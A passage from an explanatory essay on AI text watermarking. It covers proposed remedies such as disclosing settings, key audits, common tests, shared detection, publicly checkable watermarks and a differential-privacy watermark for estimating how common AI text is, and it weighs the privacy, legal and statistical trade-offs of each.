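Nemecek and colleagues propose several remedies, two of which a company could carry out alone. One is to publish the same model's answers to the same prompts with the watermark on and off. This would show whether Claude's own watermark harms its prose or code. They say producing the answers only requires changing a configuration setting, so companies have chosen not to do it.

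If about 60 percent of unmarked programs worked, the test would need roughly 4,200 programs in each set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point drop, and about 38,000 in each to detect a one-point drop. An AI company can easily generate that many, but it could also pick prompts that favored its watermark, so independent researchers should choose the prompts.

The same remedy includes a detector that reports its score. Existing detectors calculate a score internally, but their public versions show only a verdict. With scores, researchers could measure how much rewriting removes Claude's watermark and how often the detector flags text that a person wrote and Claude edited. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed text, although many honest writers worry about this case. Anthropic doesn't say on its help page whether researchers in its private preview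 see a score.

A score would also help people evade detection, because they could keep rewording a passage until its score fell far enough. Susser and colleagues cite this as a "detection dilemma", in which a detector becomes less effective as more people gain access to it. A company could limit the risk by giving scores only to vetted researchers and capping their queries, but ordinary users would then have to rely on those researchers.

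The other remedy a company could carry out alone is to disclose its watermark settings, including how strongly the key influences word choice and whether the software switches the watermark off where the model has little choice. Anthropic writes that when only one word is right, "the watermark isn't applied". This could mean that the software has a cutoff, or just that the key has no effect when there are no alternative words. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to publish any cutoff and the share of each kind of text that falls below it. People could then see whether the watermark is largely missing from, say, short factual answers.

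Nemecek and colleagues argue that disclosing a watermark's settings would not make the watermark easier to remove, because the removal methods that work, such as paraphrasing, don't depend on the settings. But the company would be reporting its own settings, so researchers would need watermarked text and a detector that reports scores to check them. The company might also change the settings with its next model.

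### Auditing the keys

Neither remedy would settle the tracking claim, since separate keys for each customer could produce equally good text and equally accurate detection. To settle it, an auditor would have to find out how many keys exist, how the company assigns and replaces them, and who holds them. The auditor could also send requests from several ordinary accounts and trace each one through the company's software to see which key it used.

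Nemecek and colleagues point out that auditors already examine key management in other security-critical fields, but that no body is accredited to do so for AI watermarks. National regulators could do part of this job. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must give market surveillance authorities documentation and access to their marking and detection systems on reasoned request. The Code doesn't specify whether that access includes how a company assigns its keys. Confidentiality rules also protect trade secrets, so the public might see a regulator's conclusion but not the evidence behind it.

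An audit can create a security risk, because anyone who sees the secret key could leak it, and others could then forge or remove the watermark. A well-designed audit would let the auditor test the system without taking a copy of the key. One inspection would not be enough, because the company could change its practice after the auditor left. An auditor that the company chose and paid also might not persuade people who already distrust the company.

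Even a convincing audit of the watermark keys would not rule out tracing through stored conversations, so users would need to know that the audit covered only the watermark.

### A common test

Test results for text watermarks are hard to compare because researchers use different passage lengths, measures and kinds of editing. Detectors do better on long passages, so a company could truthfully advertise a high detection rate while a critic truthfully quoted a low one for the same watermark. A common test protocol would fix the passage lengths, false-positive rates and kinds of editing in advance.

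An outside check of watermarking should also cover several languages. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages that found uneven text quality and detection. Researchers have also found that after-the-fact detectors flag non-native English writers more often. Nemecek and colleagues caution against assuming that watermark detectors, which don't judge style, share this bias.

The Code already requires companies to measure error rates on texts of varying length and content, which Nemecek and colleagues partly overlook when they criticize it. But until recognized benchmarks exist, companies can use their own, and they don't have to involve independent experts. The AI Act allows the European Commission to impose common rules if the Code proves inadequate. That seems unlikely soon, because the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate.

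A fixed test also has drawbacks, because companies could tune their watermarks to it and new rewriting tools could soon make it outdated. Whoever ran the test would have to keep some of its material secret and replace that material regularly, which takes money and staff.

### Shared detection and a right to appeal

Nemecek and colleagues also want one common way to submit a text to every company's detector. The Code's deadline for this is in February 2027. According to Freshfields, companies can adopt a standard interface that passes queries to the right detector, add a publicly readable "signpost" to the content that names the detector to use, run a shared service, or propose something comparable.

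Checking a text with many detectors produces more false accusations unless each detector becomes stricter. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, the chance that at least one flags a particular human text is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18 percent

To bring the combined rate of false flags back to 1 percent, each detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one text in 2,000, and it would then miss more marked texts. A signpost showing which single detector to use could avoid this problem, but it would add another machine-readable mark to content whose hidden marks already worry people.

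Someone who checks a confidential draft may also have to send it to an AI company. Under the Code, companies must delete the text immediately after the check, but users can't confirm that they do.

An accused writer may have no access to the detector that flagged her work, since companies can limit text detection to verified experts. The Code does require companies to provide, on request, a signed record of a result that includes the time of the check and a digital fingerprint of the text. She could use this record to show that an accuser had tested a different version, but it wouldn't show whether the detector had made a mistake, and the Code gives her no way to appeal the result.

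In a fair appeal, someone independent of the company would run the detector again, explain its error rate for a text of that length, and look at the writer's notes and drafts. Schools and publishers would have to pay for the reviewer's time. Even then, the reviewer could settle only whether the text probably carries the mark. The mark might be there because the writer used Claude for a translation and did nothing wrong.

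### A watermark anyone could check

Companies would have less control over detection if anyone could run it. This is currently risky because the key that detects a watermark can also create one. Susser and colleagues warn that anyone with the key could put Claude's watermark on text Claude didn't write.

Digital signatures avoid this by using two keys. A company signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key but can't forge it. But a watermark has to survive some editing, and an ordinary signature fails if even one character changes.

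Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, tried to combine the two for images. Their design calculates a short numerical summary of the image that should stay nearly the same when someone crops or compresses it. It then signs the summary and hides the summary and its signature in the image. To check an image, a program verifies the signature and compares the hidden summary with a newly calculated one.

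They proved that such a watermark can exist if the summary meets certain conditions, one of which is that nobody can alter an image so that its summary matches that of a different image. None of the software they tested met this condition. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, one of the best programs scored 0.986 at telling altered copies from different images. After an attacker changed each color value by at most 4 steps out of 255, the program scored 0.057.

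Text would be harder still because it has much less room for hidden data. The shortest signature that Fairoze and colleagues describe at the usual level of security takes 384 bits. If a text had eight flexible words in 55, as in Every's example, and each carried one bit, the signature alone would need about 2,600 words, without any extra bits to help it survive editing. Researchers have designed publicly checkable watermarks for text, but Susser and colleagues report theoretical results suggesting that such watermarks are unlikely to be very robust.

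A public key would also partly address the tracking claim. If every customer's text matched the same published key, customers could see that they all shared it, but they couldn't rule out a second, secret mark in the same text.

### Counting AI text without exposing writers

Another approach is to make the watermark too weak to identify any single text. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, designed such a watermark to estimate how common AI text is in a large collection, the use that Susser and colleagues favor.

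Their idea comes from surveys about sensitive subjects. To estimate how many people have used illegal drugs, a researcher can have each person follow a random procedure that sometimes changes their answer. A "yes" then doesn't prove that the person has used drugs, but the researcher knows how often the procedure changes answers, so she can still estimate the share of the group who have.

The watermark uses a secret key to label every possible response green or red, with even odds. When the model writes a green response, the software accepts it. If the response is red, the software accepts it only some of the time and otherwise has the model write another. Marked responses are therefore green more often than other texts.

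A number called ε (epsilon) limits how far the watermark can change the probability of any response. If p(y) is the probability that the model would write response y without the watermark, and q(y) is the probability with it, then for every key

exp(−ε) × p(y) ≤ q(y) ≤ exp(ε) × p(y)

This is a form of differential privacy. When ε is 1, the watermark can raise or lower the probability of a response by a factor of at most about 2.7. At this setting, the software accepts red responses 37 percent of the time, and about 73 percent of marked responses end up green.

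Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an essay came from the marked model. A green result raises that chance to 59 percent, and a red result lowers it to 35 percent. Neither result would justify an accusation by itself, but the teacher could have grounds for suspicion besides the watermark, such as invented references.

The bound also protects people if a company secretly gives each customer a separate key. Under it, one text can raise the probability of any particular key by a factor of at most exp(2ε), or about 7.4 when ε is 1. With 1,000 equally likely customers, the chance that a given one produced the text could rise from 0.1 percent to at most 0.74 percent.

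To estimate how common marked texts are in a collection, an analyst counts the share H that are green. If unmarked texts are green half the time and marked ones 73.1 percent of the time, the estimated share of marked texts is

(H − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5)

If 1,046 of 2,000 posts on a website are green, the estimate is about 10 percent. Random variation alone gives it a margin of error of almost 10 points either way, so the analyst would need a much larger sample to measure such a small share precisely.

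Han and Hashimoto tested the watermark on four small open models. They mixed marked and unmarked web text in sets of 2,000 and varied the marked share from 10 to 90 percent. When ε was 1, the average estimate was off by about 0.4 percentage points, and individual estimates mostly fell within about 7 points of the average. With a weaker privacy limit (ε at 3), that range narrowed to about 3 points. In a harder test with 100 essays on a single topic and ε at 2, the typical error was about 11 points. Code was harder still, especially when few programs carried the mark.

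The watermark takes far more computing than SynthID-Text because the model sometimes has to generate a response again. With ε at 1, the model made just under 1.5 attempts per response on average. A company that generated every response in full before accepting it would generate almost 50% more text.

The design also loses most resistance to editing. The color depends on the exact text, so even a small edit gives the text a new random color, and the analyst can no longer distinguish it from unmarked text. If people edit 40 percent of the marked posts before publishing them, the estimate will be about 40 percent too low.

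The privacy guarantee covers a single text and weakens as someone publishes more. If 15 of a student's 20 texts are green, the odds that the marked model wrote all 20 rather than none rise about 13-fold. Han and Hashimoto acknowledge that they can't guarantee privacy over unlimited use by one person.

They hope users will have less reason to disguise their text if it can't expose them, but they didn't test this with users. The study by Cummings and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because short descriptions of differential privacy did not make people measurably more willing to share their data.

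This watermark would also be hard to reconcile with European law, which requires companies to make AI output detectable. Under the Code, detection is meant to help people recognize content from a company's system, but Han and Hashimoto designed their watermark so that no one can reliably recognize a single text. A company might need to add a stronger watermark, which would undo the privacy benefit.

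If the law changed to allow the weaker watermark on its own, users would still have to trust the company to use it as described. The company could set ε too high or add a second mark, and outsiders would again need an audit to find out.
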